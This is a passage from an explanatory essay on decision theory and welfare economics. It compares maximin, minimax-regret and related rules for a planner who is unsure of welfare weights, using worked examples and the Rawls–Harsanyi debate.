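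Adding or subtracting the same amount from one person's numbers under every option can change which option the worst-case rule picks. Suppose Ann were 4 points worse off under both X and Z. X would then give 4 to each person and score 4, while Z would give Ann 1.5 and Ben 5.5 and score 2.83, so the planner would switch from Z to X. Under any fixed weighting, the difference between the two sums would stay the same, so the unanimity ranking would not change. A planner who uses the worst-case rule therefore has to know how well off people are, not just how much they gain or lose.

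### Impartiality leaves the choice open

Rawls and Harsanyi both asked what a person would choose for society without knowing which member they would turn out to be. Harsanyi gave this person an equal chance of being anyone, which makes average welfare the standard. X and Y would then tie with an average of 6, above Z. Rawls denied that the person has any basis for assigning probabilities and arrived at maximin.

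Gajdos and Kandil (2008), in *The ignorant observer*, built a model that includes both positions. Ann's weight becomes the observer's probability of turning out to be Ann, and complete ignorance means that every probability distribution over people is possible. The observer ranks pairs, each made up of an allocation and a set of possible distributions. Among the axioms are these:

- If one allocation is better than another under every distribution in a set, it is better given the whole set.
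- A mixture of two equally good allocations is at least as good as either.
- The range of possible welfare, from worst to best, is the same whoever the observer turns out to be.

Gajdos and Kandil prove that such an observer scores an allocation by its lowest expected welfare over some subset of the possible distributions. How far the observer shrinks the set depends on their attitude to uncertainty. Two more axioms fix the shape of the subset. Anonymity makes people's names irrelevant. Restricted neutrality says that if two equally good allocations share the same least favourable distribution, mixing them brings no improvement. Under complete ignorance the score becomes

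θ × minimum + (1 − θ) × average,

which is the formula derived above with θ in place of e. Each person's numbers must first be put on a scale that runs from 0 for their worst possible outcome to 1 for their best. If X, Y and Z were the only possible outcomes, X would become (1, 0), Y (0, 1) and Z (0.58, 0.25). Z would still win at θ = 1/3 and would lose to both of the others once θ fell below 1/4.

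Harsanyi's standard is the case θ = 0 and Rawls's is θ = 1. Both are impartial, so Gajdos and Kandil conclude that impartiality cannot decide between them. The two standards differ in the observer's attitude to uncertainty. At θ = 1, the observer must be at least as willing to be the worst-off person for certain as to remain ignorant, which Gajdos and Kandil find very unlikely. At θ = 0, the observer must be indifferent between (1, 0), (0, 1) and an equal split of (1/2, 1/2), which ignores fairness. Gajdos and Kandil recommend a value in between.

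Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, also doubts that either side made a technical mistake. In Moehler's account, Rawls's model expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses an ideal of impersonality, so choosing between them is a moral decision.

Gajdos and Kandil acknowledge a drawback of restricted neutrality. Among three people, their formula gives (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2, 0) the same score, although the last is more equal between the first two people and no worse for the third. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) raises a similar objection to mixing total welfare with the minimum, because the mixture gives extra consideration to the worst-off party but not to other disadvantaged ones. The generalised Gini rule avoids the problem. With weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, it scores the more equal allocation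 2/9 and the other two 1/9 each.

### Before or after the draw

The previous section valued lotteries by each person's expected welfare, which economists call the ex ante method. The lottery that selects X with probability 2/3 and Y with probability 1/3 then scores 6, which is higher than Z's score. A planner could instead use the ex post method, which scores the result of each possible draw and averages the scores. That gives (2/3 × 5.33) + (1/3 × 4.67) = 5.11, which is lower than Z's score.

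Mongin and Pivato illustrate the conflict with an insurance scheme, using maximin. Without insurance, one person gets −1 if bad luck strikes and 4 otherwise, while another gets 2.5 either way. With insurance, the first person gets 1 after bad luck and 3 otherwise, and the second gets 2 either way. If the chance of bad luck is 0.3, insurance scores 2 against 2.5 for no insurance under the ex ante method, but 1.70 against 1.45 under the ex post method.

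*On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) gives a case for combining ex ante and ex post maximin. Suppose a fair coin decides whether two people both get 1 or both get 0. That seems better than using the coin to decide which of them gets 1, which in turn seems better than always giving the 1 to the same person. Ex ante maximin scores the three arrangements 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so it ties the first two. Ex post maximin scores them 1/2, 0 and 0, so it ties the last two. Averaging the two sets of scores gives 1/2, 1/4 and 0, which ranks all three in the intended order.

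Ben-Porath and colleagues had a technical reason for adopting the min-of-means formula. The min-of-means family of indices includes an average of the expected Gini and the Gini of expected incomes, whereas another family, which contains the Gini index and the minimum income, does not. Mongin and Pivato likewise prove that any weighted average of the ex ante and ex post scores is a worst-case score, for a suitable set of weights on combinations of people and states of the world.

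For Ann and Ben, the lottery scores 5.56, just above Z, when the two methods have equal weight. The lottery wins whenever the ex ante method gets more than 7/16 of the weight. A planner who uses only the ex ante method has a further problem, because after drawing X they would prefer Z.

### Harsanyi's attack on maximin

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, begins with a choice between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one that requires a flight to Chicago, with a tiny chance of a crash. Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, so it requires choosing the New York job however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi adds that anyone who followed the principle consistently could never cross a street.

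The moral examples have the same structure. A doctor has one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. The difference principle requires the doctor to give the dose to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the healthy patient would gain far more. In another example, the principle requires society to fund a trivial improvement for its worst-off member even if the cost deprives many others of higher education.

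In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) answers part of this by separating the standard for distributing goods from the rule for choosing under uncertainty, and giving reasons for the first that do not depend on the second. The doctor's choice is then still relevant to distribution, but the Chicago flight is not. Rawls also restricted maximin to large-scale institutions. Harsanyi replied in a postscript that the examples do not depend on scale, since a health service must also decide whether to favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, and that choice affects hundreds of thousands of people. Mongin and Pivato also think that Rawls dismissed small cases too quickly, because such cases can represent whole types of society.

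Limiting the set of weights is a better reply. In the job example, if the chance of a crash is between zero and one in a million, the worst-case rule uses one in a million and favours accepting the Chicago job. In the doctor's case, suppose the healthier patient's welfare is 10 if treated and 2 if not, and the cancer patient's is 1 if treated and 0 if not. Maximin favours treating the cancer patient. But if each patient's weight can range only from 1/3 to 2/3, the worst-case score is 3.33 for treating the healthier patient and 1.33 for treating the cancer patient. The choice would reverse only if W allowed the cancer patient to count for more than eight times as much as the healthier one.

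Mongin and Pivato find the exchange between Rawls and Harsanyi crude in retrospect, because both men considered only the average and the minimum, and nothing in between. Harsanyi accepted that maximin can be a useful approximation, for example in setting income tax, where it requires few detailed comparisons of people's welfare.

Limiting the set of weights does not answer Harsanyi's argument about probabilities. When someone has to bet for or against a candidate, their choice shows whether they treat the candidate's chance of winning as above or below one half. Similarly, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst possibility were almost certain, even if they never state a probability. The worst-case rule is even harder to defend against this argument, since it scores X with one weighting and Y with another. A planner who picks Z from the three options is not acting on any weighting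 in W.

### One person's small loss

Harsanyi's complaint about trivial interests can still apply when W excludes the extreme weightings. The lowest weighted sum is (1 − e) × average + e × minimum, which gives the worst-off person 1 + ne/(1 − e) times as much weight as anyone else. With e = 1/3, the worst-off person gets twice the weight of the other person in a population of two, and 500,001 times the weight of anyone else in a population of a million. At this value of e, one point lost by the worst-off person outweighs half a point gained by each other person, however large the population.

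This can lead to very bad choices, as Nero's case shows. Suppose Nero was the unhappiest person in Rome and still would have been after the fire, which gave him 10 points and took 1 from each of a million others. The fire lowers the average by about 1 and raises the minimum by 10, so at e = 1/3 the score rises by about 2.67, and burning the city ranks above sparing it.

The fault lies in the shape of W, not in the worst-case rule itself. If nobody may count for more than twice anybody else, the fire is worse under every weighting, because Nero's gain, even doubled, is 20 against a loss of a million. Judging options by the average welfare of the worst-off tenth also rules out the fire, since that average falls by about 1. But this test ignores everyone else, so it would accept any loss to them that didn't make them the worst-off, in return for a slight gain to the worst-off tenth. With a limit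 on the ratio between weights, everyone's interests count and no one person's can dominate.

### How wide should the set be?

The planner's choice between X and Z depends on whether the lower end of W is above or below 0.375. The worst-case rule doesn't determine where that end should be, so a planner who dislikes inequality could choose a wide W and present the result as caution.

The dependence is easy to expose, however. Because widening W moves the choice only towards equal distributions, the planner can publish the point at which it changes. Critics can then argue about the single question of whether a point of Ben's welfare may count for more than 5/3 as much as a point of Ann's. If it may, the rule chooses Z, and otherwise it chooses X. The upper end of W makes no difference to this comparison because Ann is at least as well off as Ben under both options. Mononen gives a similar example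 in which one person is always worse off than the other and the rule never uses most of the weights in the set.

The case for the worst-case rule depends on what the width of W represents. If it represents ignorance of a true weight, evidence that narrowed the range from 1/3–2/3 to 0.45–0.55 would switch the planner from Z to X, even though that evidence would have no bearing on how bad inequality is. The rule treats doubt about the weights as if it were dislike of inequality. If W represents disagreement between people with settled views, the rule makes more sense, because Z is worth at least 5.5 by everyone's standard. Even then, choosing Z over X raises the lowest possible sum by only 0.17, and at w = 2/3 it gives up 1.17.

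## What follows from choosing the option with the smallest possible regret?

The worst-case rule does not count the 1.17 points that the planner gives up at w = 2/3 by choosing Z over X. Under the regret rule, the planner works out how far each option falls short of the best one at each admissible weighting and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

The idea comes from statistics. Abraham Wald had proposed judging an act by its worst result. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) argues for judging it instead by its worst shortfall from the best result available. Savage's example is a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1, while using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Under Wald's rule, the owner throws the ladder away even after a fallible test strongly suggests that it is sound, because acting on the test could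 still lose more than 1. But throwing away a sound ladder is also a mistake, with a shortfall of 2, and counting that mistake gives the owner a reason to heed the test.

### Only the corners matter

The regret of option x under weighting w is the highest weighted sum on the menu minus x's own:

R(x, w) = max over y of S(y, w) − S(x, w).

The planner finds the largest value of R(x, w) over W for each option and picks the option for which it is smallest.

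Regret is convex in the weights, so its largest value always occurs at a corner of W. Suppose a weighting w is a mixture of w′ and w″, and y is the best option under w. The gap between y and x is linear in the weights, so x's regret at w is an average of the gaps at w′ and w″. Each of those gaps is at most x's regret at that weighting, because regret measures the gap to the best option, which may not be y there. So x's regret at w is at most an average of its regrets at w′ and w″, and therefore no more than the larger of them. Every weighting in W is a mixture of corners, so x's regret is never larger than it is at the worst corner.

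An option's largest regret equals the biggest lead that any rival has over it under any weighting in W. The table lists these leads for Ann and Ben.

| Option | Biggest lead of X over it | Biggest lead of Y over it | Biggest lead of Z over it | Largest regret when all three are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 2.00 | 0.17 | 2.00 |
| Y | 2.00 | – | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| Z | 1.17 | 1.83 | – | 1.83 |

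When all three options are available, the planner chooses Z. The regret rule, like the worst-case rule, can therefore select an option that is not best under any weighting. It never selects an option that another option beats under every weighting in W, because the other option would have less regret under each of them.

The argument for the rule is that it limits how wrong the planner can be. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) make this point about medical decisions, noting that a method with a small maximum regret is close to the best in every possible case. The guarantee weakens as the maximum regret grows, however. Savage thought the rule acceptable roughly when the smallest achievable maximum is small compared with what other serious candidates risk. Z's maximum regret is 1.83, barely below the 2.0 of X and Y.

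A coin flip between X and Y does much better, scoring only 1.0 less than the best option at each end of the range. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park 2026) describes the game that statisticians use to find such solutions. An imaginary opponent picks the weighting, at random if necessary, to make the planner's regret large. Here the opponent picks each end of the range half the time, so the average weight is 1/2, and at that weight the coin flip ties with X and Y for the highest score. When the menu contains every lottery over its options, the regret choice is always best under some weighting in W, so Levi's objection to Z no longer applies.

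### A rule for groups

If W contains every weighting, each of its corners gives one person all the weight. Regret at Ann's corner is how far Ann's number for the option falls below Ann's number for Ann's favourite. The planner therefore minimises the largest loss any one person suffers relative to their own favourite option. Ann and Ben lose 0 and 6 under X, 6 and 0 under Y, and 2.5 and 4.5 under Z, so the planner again chooses Z.

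Savage proposed the same rule for groups such as juries, whose members share a scale of values but disagree about the facts. Each member judges how much worse a proposed act is than the act they think best, and the group chooses the act that makes the largest of these losses as small as possible. An objector therefore can't offer an alternative that gives every member a smaller loss. Savage nevertheless called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or fifty do.

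In Nero's case, he loses 10 points if the city survives, while no one loses more than 1 point if it burns. The rule therefore favours the fire, even if Nero was the happiest person in Rome. Limiting the ratio between weights again solves the problem, because sparing the city then has no regret.

Savage had in mind a "rather nebulous" group, such as all the specialists in a field. An investigator lists the opinions that these specialists would consider reasonable and looks for an act that none of them would call a serious mistake. A set of admissible weightings resembles that list more than it resembles an electorate, so it matters less that the rule ignores how many people hold each opinion.

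Lim and Park use a slightly different formula for a decision maker with a set of probabilities, which takes the shortfall from the best act in each state and then averages. When people replace states, the formula compares every option with an outcome that no option provides, in which Ann and Ben each get their own favourite. The largest regrets are then 4 for X, 4 for Y and 3.83 for Z, so the choice is still Z. If the menu contains only X and Z, the largest regrets are 1.0 for X and 1.67 for Z, so the choice is X.

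### An option that nobody chooses

The choice changes in the same way under the original definition. With only X and Z available, the largest regret is 0.17 for X and 1.17 for Z, so the planner chooses X. Adding Y makes the planner switch to Z, even though the planner does not choose Y.

This happens because Y raises the best available score at low values of w. When the menu is only X and Z, the best score at w = 1/3 is Z's 5.5, and X falls 0.17 short of it. Y scores 7.33 there, which adds 1.83 to the regret of both X and Z. Z's regret at w = 2/3 is still 1.17, but this is no longer its largest regret. The comparison between X and Z now depends only on w = 1/3, where Z is ahead by 0.17, and X's much bigger lead at w = 2/3 has no influence. Any option that scores above 6.5 at w = 1/3, and no more than X at w = 2/3, also puts Z ahead of X.

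No ranking of the options can produce this pattern, since it would have to put X above Z and Z above X. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a player may choose any of three moves when all are available, but only one of the remaining two when the third is removed. The worst-case rule never does this, because an option's lowest sum does not depend on which other options are available.

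The effect gives whoever draws up the menu power over the choice. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that, for a finite list of scenarios, any option that is the sole best in one scenario can become the regret choice if a suitable new option is added. In the case of Ann and Ben, the two corners serve as the scenarios, and the planner chooses Z if nothing is added. If someone adds an option that gives Ann 12 and Ben nothing, the largest regrets become 2.0 for X, 2.5 for Z, and 3.33 for both Y and the new option, so the planner chooses X. If the added option instead gives Ben 12 and Ann nothing, they become 2.0 for Y, 2.5 for Z, and 2.67 for both X and the new option, so the planner chooses Y.

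### Pairs and circles

With two people and two options, the rule chooses whichever option scores higher at the middle weight. X's lead over Z is a linear function of w that rises from −0.17 at w = 1/3 to 1.17 at w = 2/3, so X's maximum regret is 0.17 and Z's is 1.17. X's maximum regret is smaller whenever the leads at the two ends add up to more than zero, which happens exactly when X leads at the midpoint. At w = 1/2, X scores 6 and Z scores 5.5, so the rule chooses X.

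The planner therefore compares any two options as if Ann and Ben had equal weight. In these comparisons, X and Y tie, and each is better than Z. But when all three are available, the planner chooses Z.

With more people, even the choices from pairs can conflict. Consider three people and the options A = (3, 3, 0), B = (1, 4, 1) and C = (2, 2, 2), with every weighting admissible. Replacing B with A gives the first person 2 more and each of the others 1 less. The largest regret is therefore 1 for A and 2 for B, so the planner picks A. By the same reasoning, the planner picks B over C and C over A, so the choices form a cycle. When all three options are available, each has a largest regret of 2, and the planner may pick any of them under the rule.

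The circle can arise without extreme weightings. If nobody may count for more than twice anybody else, the winner of each pair has a largest regret of 0.4 and the loser 0.5. The circle is possible only because W is lopsided. Some of its corners double one person's weight and others double two people's, and the two kinds lie at different distances from equal weights. If every weighting in W had another directly opposite it across a central weighting, the planner would decide every pair by the central weighting and no circle could arise. A range of weightings for two people always has this symmetry.

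### Chernoff's objection

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the remaining ones. The underlying principle, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that anyone who would not choose an option from a menu should not choose it when more options are added. The planner who chooses X over Z but switches to Z once Y is available violates this principle.

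Savage accepted that the objection had force and illustrated it with a customer who learns that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken. But he denied that it was fatal, because nobody had said that the rule identifies the best act. It is a rule of thumb for situations in which people can't say what "best" means, and anyone with a consistent ordering that also respected Savage's other principles would in effect have settled on exact probabilities. He also thought the reversal quite natural for a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after learning that goose is available.

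Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, makes a more radical reply. Manski observes that Chernoff only reported a feeling and never argued that minimising regret leads to worse results. A decision maker wants to do well on the menu they actually have, so what they would have chosen from another menu is irrelevant. On this view, circular choices are also acceptable, unless one option is at least as good as another in every state. In Manski's example, a farmer has three identical fields. One can take corn or soy, another can take soy or lie fallow, and the third can take corn or lie fallow. Corn earns 2 in one state and loses 1 in the other, soy does the reverse, and fallow land earns nothing. If the farmer plants corn in the first field and soy in the second and leaves the third fallow, the choices form a circle and earn 1 in either state. Every plan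 without a circle earns nothing or makes a loss in one of the states.

Manski's argument suits a one-time decision. But a ministry or an automated system that decides many cases will face some menus with Y and some without it, and the people affected can compare the results.

The dispute also depends on what W represents. If it represents people who disagree, the largest regret is the biggest complaint any of them could make, and complaints reasonably depend on what else was possible. Those who favour w = 1/3 have only a small complaint against X when the alternative is Z, and a considerably larger one when the planner has also rejected Y. If W represents ignorance of a true weight, the reversal is much harder to defend, because the presence of Y is no evidence about Ann's weight and doesn't change how much better or worse Z would be than X under any weighting.

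### What singles the rule out

The mathematician John Milnor was already comparing rules of this kind by their axioms in the early 1950s (Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, is the first such study by Milnor). Several of the axioms for the worst-case rule, including aversion to inequality, also hold for the regret rule within any one menu. Later authors combine them with two more, restated here for welfare weights:

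- Mixing every option on the menu with the same extra option, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
- Adding an option that is never strictly best does not change the order of the others.

The last axiom limits how much the menu can affect the choice. *Maximin Safety* (2015) defines an option as never strictly optimal if, in every state, something else on the menu is at least as good. Here each weighting is treated as a state. Z meets the definition when X and Y are available, so removing it leaves the regrets of X and Y at 2.0 each. The axiom also rules out the decoy effect, in which a slightly worse copy of X makes people more likely to choose X. The copy is never best, so it leaves every regret unchanged. A decoy can change a regret minimiser's choice only if it is the best option under some weighting, as the options worth 12 to one person were.

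The regret rule satisfies the axiom about mixing, unlike the worst-case rule, as Stoye (2011) shows in a comparison of the main criteria in statistical decision theory. Mixing every option with the same extra one shrinks all the regrets in the same proportion and so keeps them in the same order, but it can change the order of the lowest sums. Regret also depends only on differences between options, so it does not matter how well off people are to begin with. When Ann was 4 points worse off under both X and Z, the worst-case rule switched from Z to X, but the regret rule picks X from that pair either way.

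A planner with a single weighting satisfies all of these axioms, and the resulting ranking does not depend on the menu. A planner who uses a set of weightings and still wants a complete ranking must give up at least one of these properties. The worst-case rule gives up the axiom about mixing, and the regret rule gives up independence of the menu. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses this as a test of whether someone who minimises regret is unsure of the probabilities, since failures of menu independence show that they are. With one weighting, the regret rule picks the option with the highest weighted sum, so changing the menu cannot reverse the ranking.

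### A trial on votes

In *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (2016), Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues tested a regret rule on a problem where the uncertainty is about people's welfare numbers rather than the weights. Each voter ranks the options and has hidden utilities that fit the ranking and add up to 1. The rule selects a fixed number of options, and each voter's welfare is their utility for their favourite among those selected. A selection's regret is the largest amount by which its average welfare could fall short of the best selection's, across all utilities that fit the rankings.

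The worst-case bounds are not encouraging. If the selection covers no more than half of the options, the lowest regret that a rule that doesn't use chance can guarantee is 1/2 per voter. Average results in the simulations were far better. These had 8 voters, 10 options and selections of one to four, with 10,000 runs for each setting. The utilities came from random draws, from more than 50,000 people's ratings of 150 jokes, and from random utilities fitted to real rankings of things like sushi and T-shirt designs.

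The regret rule did better on average than nine familiar voting rules, including plurality and the Borda count. It also beat a rule designed to minimise distortion, the ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare achieved, even when the rules were judged by distortion. The researchers deployed the regret rule on RoboVote, a website for group decisions.

This is good evidence that guarding against large shortfalls need not lose much welfare in ordinary cases. It is weaker evidence about choosing with a set of weightings, because Caragiannis and colleagues made every voter's utilities add up to 1. That fixed the comparison between people in advance, which W leaves open.

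### Softer edges

The regret rule depends heavily on the corners of W, which are also the weightings a planner is least sure of including. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, November 2026) proposes softening such boundaries by giving each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1 instead of declaring it possible or impossible. These degrees need not have any particular sum. The rule multiplies the regret in each state by the state's degree of membership and chooses the option whose largest product is smallest. An earlier version, in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), attached such weights to probability distributions.

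A planner who doesn't know the true weight can treat each value of w as a state. Suppose values from 0.45 to 0.55 have full membership and the rest of the range from 1/3 to 2/3 has membership m. X's largest product of membership and regret is then the greater of 2m and 0.6, as is Y's. Z's is the greater of 1.83m and 0.9. The planner chooses Z if m is above 0.45, and either X or Y if m is below 0.45. The 0.9 comes from w = 0.45, which is not a corner of W, so checking only the corners is no longer enough.

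Dominitz and Manski set three conditions for a reasonable rule of this kind. If one option is at least as good as another in every possible state, and better in some, it should rank at least as high. States with zero membership should have no influence. If the chosen option is best in some state, the rule should still choose an option that is best in that state when the state's membership is raised.

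The weighted regret rule meets all three, but a worst-case rule that multiplies welfare by membership can fail the last two. If all welfare numbers are positive, every option's product is 0 in a state with zero membership, which is lower than its product in any state with positive membership. Every option then has the same worst case, so the rule cannot rank them, even though the decision maker has ruled that state out. Regret avoids this because zero is its best value, so a state with zero membership cannot make an option's worst case worse.

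## Do rules made for uncertain probabilities carry over to people's welfare?

Statisticians and decision theorists developed maximality, E-admissibility, the worst-case rule and the regret rule mainly for one person facing an uncertain future. The theorems about these rules also hold for a planner who weighs people's welfare, but some of the arguments for following the rules do not, because those arguments rely on features of gambling that are absent when a planner divides gains and losses among people.

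### From states to people

If a bent coin lands heads with a probability w between 1/3 and 2/3, a gamble that pays 8 on heads and 4 on tails has an expected payoff of 4 + 4w, which is also the weighted sum of X. The rest of the problem translates in the same way.

| Uncertain probabilities | People's welfare | Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Person | Ann; Ben |
| Probability of a state | Welfare weight | w; 1 − w |
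| Gamble, with a payoff in each state | Distribution, with a welfare number for each person | X = (8, 4) |
| Expected payoff | Weighted sum | 4 + 4w |
| Set of probabilities | W | w from 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Better in every state | Better for everyone | (5.6, 5.6) against Z |
| Sure payoff | Equal distribution | Z = (5.5, 5.5) |

A proof that uses only the payoffs and the numbers that multiply them holds whether those numbers are probabilities or welfare weights. The results about which options each rule permits therefore carry over unchanged, provided that everyone's welfare is measured in a common unit, as money payoffs are.

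The case for using a set at all also carries over. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) consider a person who can rank any two sure payoffs but not every pair of gambles. This person prefers gambles that pay more in every state and never reverses a preference when both gambles are mixed with the same third one. If the person's ranking is also transitive and has no jumps, it must be the unanimity ranking for some set of probabilities. Danan and colleagues reach the matching result for people in their version of Harsanyi's theorem. If each person has a complete ranking of lotteries, and society respects unanimous preferences and satisfies the usual axioms except completeness, society's ranking must be the unanimity ranking for some set of weightings.

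### Every person is real

A gambler who takes X ends up with either 8 or 4, because only one side of the coin comes up, whereas a planner who chooses X leaves Ann with 8 and Ben with 4.

This difference weakens the case for the regret rule. When every weighting is admissible, Z leaves Ann 2.5 and Ben 4.5 short of their favourite options. A gambler holding Z would miss out on only one of these amounts, but Ann and Ben together miss out on both, a total of 7, compared with 6 under X or Y. The rule still picks Z because it counts only the larger shortfall.

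The worst-case rule is in one respect easier to defend when applied to people's welfare than to uncertain probabilities. Harsanyi's traveller gave up an excellent job to avoid a crash that would almost certainly never happen, but a planner who favours the worst-off person is helping someone who certainly exists. The other people exist too, so the objection is now about how much they must give up. Applied to welfare, the rule gives priority to particular people instead of guarding against what might happen, and that priority needs a moral defence.

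A gambler can also wait to see how the coin lands, and then no longer needs a rule because only one outcome has occurred. Evidence about Ann and Ben can improve the planner's estimates of their welfare, or narrow W if there is a true weight to find, but both people exist whatever the evidence shows.

### Diamond's objection

As Mononen recounts, the economist Peter Diamond used an example like the following in 1967 against Harsanyi's assumption that society's ranking satisfies independence. Suppose either Ann or Ben can have the one place on a treatment programme, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Giving it to Ann is (1, 0) and giving it to Ben is (0, 1). By symmetry, the two options are equally good. Mix each option half and half with (1, 0). The first mixture is still (1, 0), and the second is a fair coin flip for the place. Independence requires these to be equally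 good too, yet the coin flip seems fairer because it gives Ben a chance.

Gilboa and colleagues use the same numbers for a gamble on two states about which a person knows nothing. The person might treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) as equivalent for lack of a reason to prefer either, but an equal mix of the two gives 1/2 in either state, which removes the uncertainty. They conclude that independence is less compelling for choices people make without decisive reasons.

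The algebra is identical, but the benefits are different. Someone who splits a stake between the two gambles receives 1/2 whatever happens. The planner's coin flip gives the two people equal chances of the place, but one of them still ends up without it.

With weights from 1/3 to 2/3, the rules respond to Diamond's case as follows:

- Maximality and E-admissibility permit the coin flip, but they also permit giving Ann the place outright, which is best whenever w is above 1/2.
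- The worst-case rule scores the coin flip at 0.5 and each outright gift at 0.33, so it requires the coin flip. If the planner scores the result of each draw instead of the expected welfare, all three score 0.33.
- The regret rule also requires the coin flip, whose largest regret is 0.17, compared with 0.33 for each gift.

The difference between results and chances also weakens the case for E-admissibility. On the bent coin, a gambler who puts two-thirds of a stake on X and one-third on Y receives 6 whichever side comes up, so a gambler who can split stakes has no reason to take Z, which pays 5.5. The corresponding lottery between X and Y gives Ann and Ben only an expected 6 each. Mixing is therefore a more demanding axiom for a planner who cares about results than for a gambler.

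Defenders of Harsanyi, including John Broome, reply that unfair treatment is itself a harm and belongs in the description of the outcome. If being passed over without a draw lowers a person's welfare by 0.1, the outright gift to Ann gives welfare levels of (1, −0.1), and even a planner with equal weights prefers the coin flip. This preserves independence, but the planner then has to measure the harm of unfairness, and that measurement can determine which option the planner chooses.

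### Prices that nobody pays

Peter Walley's theory explains imprecise probabilities in terms of what a person would pay for a bet. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had assumed that anyone who won't buy a bet at a given price will sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley built his theory on that idea. Miranda (2012) defines a gamble's lower value as the highest price at which a person would buy it, and its upper value as the lowest price at which the person would sell it, up to an arbitrarily small margin. The gamble corresponding to X has a lower value of 5.33 and an upper value of 6.67, so at a price of 6 the person would neither buy nor sell.

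The arithmetic carries over if we treat a sure price as an equal distribution. Buying X for 5 then means moving from (5, 5) to (8, 4), which is an improvement under every admissible weighting. Ann gains 3 and Ben loses 1. A gambler who paid 5 and saw tails would also lose 1, but the gambler accepted that risk for a chance of gaining 3, whereas Ben had no such chance and did not agree to the change.

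So the price interpretation fails for weights. In Walley's theory, a person's prices are evidence of their beliefs because they pay those prices, but the planner who decides whether to exchange (5, 5) for X pays nothing. Also, we can infer a set of probabilities from someone's prices, whereas the planner needs W before any "price" for X exists.

Of these rules, maximality loses the most justification when applied to welfare. Walley defended Z on the grounds that a person who would not pay anything to replace it cannot name a better option. But the planner's refusal to charge Ann and Ben for a replacement only means that W leaves the options unranked. A defender of maximality can still rely on Sen's argument that it is reasonable to choose an option when nothing else is better.

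### Doubt and disagreement

A set of probabilities usually describes one person's uncertainty. The set of weightings W may instead describe the settled views of several judges who disagree, and it isn't obvious that rules made for one uncertain person suit such a group.

Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, argues that the same standards of rational choice apply to individuals and groups. The economist J. M. Buchanan had objected that it is inconsistent to judge a group's rationality by its members' values. Levi replies that a group counts as an agent if it is appropriate to attribute goals and choices to it and to criticise them. Such a group can pursue its members' welfare, just as one person can pursue another's. Levi also doubts that a rational agent must resolve every conflict of values before choosing, as Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, and most theorists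 of individual choice assumed. If a person may choose with such conflicts unresolved, a society may too.

This supports using rules such as E-admissibility for groups, but gives weaker support to any particular way of choosing among the options they permit. Someone torn between law and music gives up one of the careers themselves, whereas a society torn between Ann and Ben makes one of them lose out. Levi accepts that people and institutions differ in morally relevant ways.

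Disagreement between people, unlike one person's doubt, also raises the question of whether society should leave two lotteries unranked when everybody does. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) requires society to do so, within the framework of Danan and colleagues, and finds that society may then not ignore any combination of the individuals' utility functions. A planner who accepts this requirement therefore has less freedom to reduce the number of unranked pairs.

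The requirement becomes much harder to meet when people are also unsure of the facts and each holds a set of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that, in almost all such cases, society can give positive weight to only one person. Even if everyone holds the same set of several probability distributions, one person must dictate both society's values and its beliefs. Society can give everyone positive weight if they all share a single distribution. A planner with both a set of welfare weightings and a set of probabilities therefore cannot simply treat people as extra states.

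### Can choices reveal the units?

A welfare weight of 1/2 is meaningful only after someone has fixed the units of Ann's and Ben's welfare, whereas the probability that a coin lands heads does not depend on the currency of the bet.

A version of this problem also arises in probability theory. If a football fan thinks their team has an even chance of winning, and money is worth twice as much to them after a win, they will bet as if the probability were 2/3 and money were always worth the same. *Extending the Original Position* (Hammond 2013) links the two problems through Harsanyi's thought experiment, in which the unknown state is which person one will turn out to be, and the value of an outcome depends on that state.

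Critics of Harsanyi's theorem argue that its weights are meaningless because nobody can separate them from the units of welfare by observing society's preferences. Mononen shows that this separation is possible for most planners who follow the worst-case rule. For example, a planner might admit weights from 1/3 to 2/3. When Ann is worse off than Ben, this planner counts one point for Ann as much as two for Ben. When Ann is better off, the rate is reversed. An observer who doesn't know the units can find where the rate changes. If it changes wherever Ann's recorded number is twice Ben's, Ann's scale is twice as fine. After correcting for that, the observer can infer the weights 1/3 and 2/3 from the rates on either side. This method doesn't work for a planner with a single weighting, who always trades at the same rate.

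Mononen proves that the weights and utilities can be identified exactly when W has an interior, meaning that some weighting in W can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving W. The utilities are then fixed except for a change of scale and zero point common to everyone. The theorem assumes that people's welfare can vary independently, and it leaves out any weights that never affect the planner's choices. An equivalent condition is that every transfer between people changes society's score in some situation. If a third person, Carl, always had the same weight as Ann, moving a point from one to the other would never change the score, so W would have no interior even if it contained many weightings.

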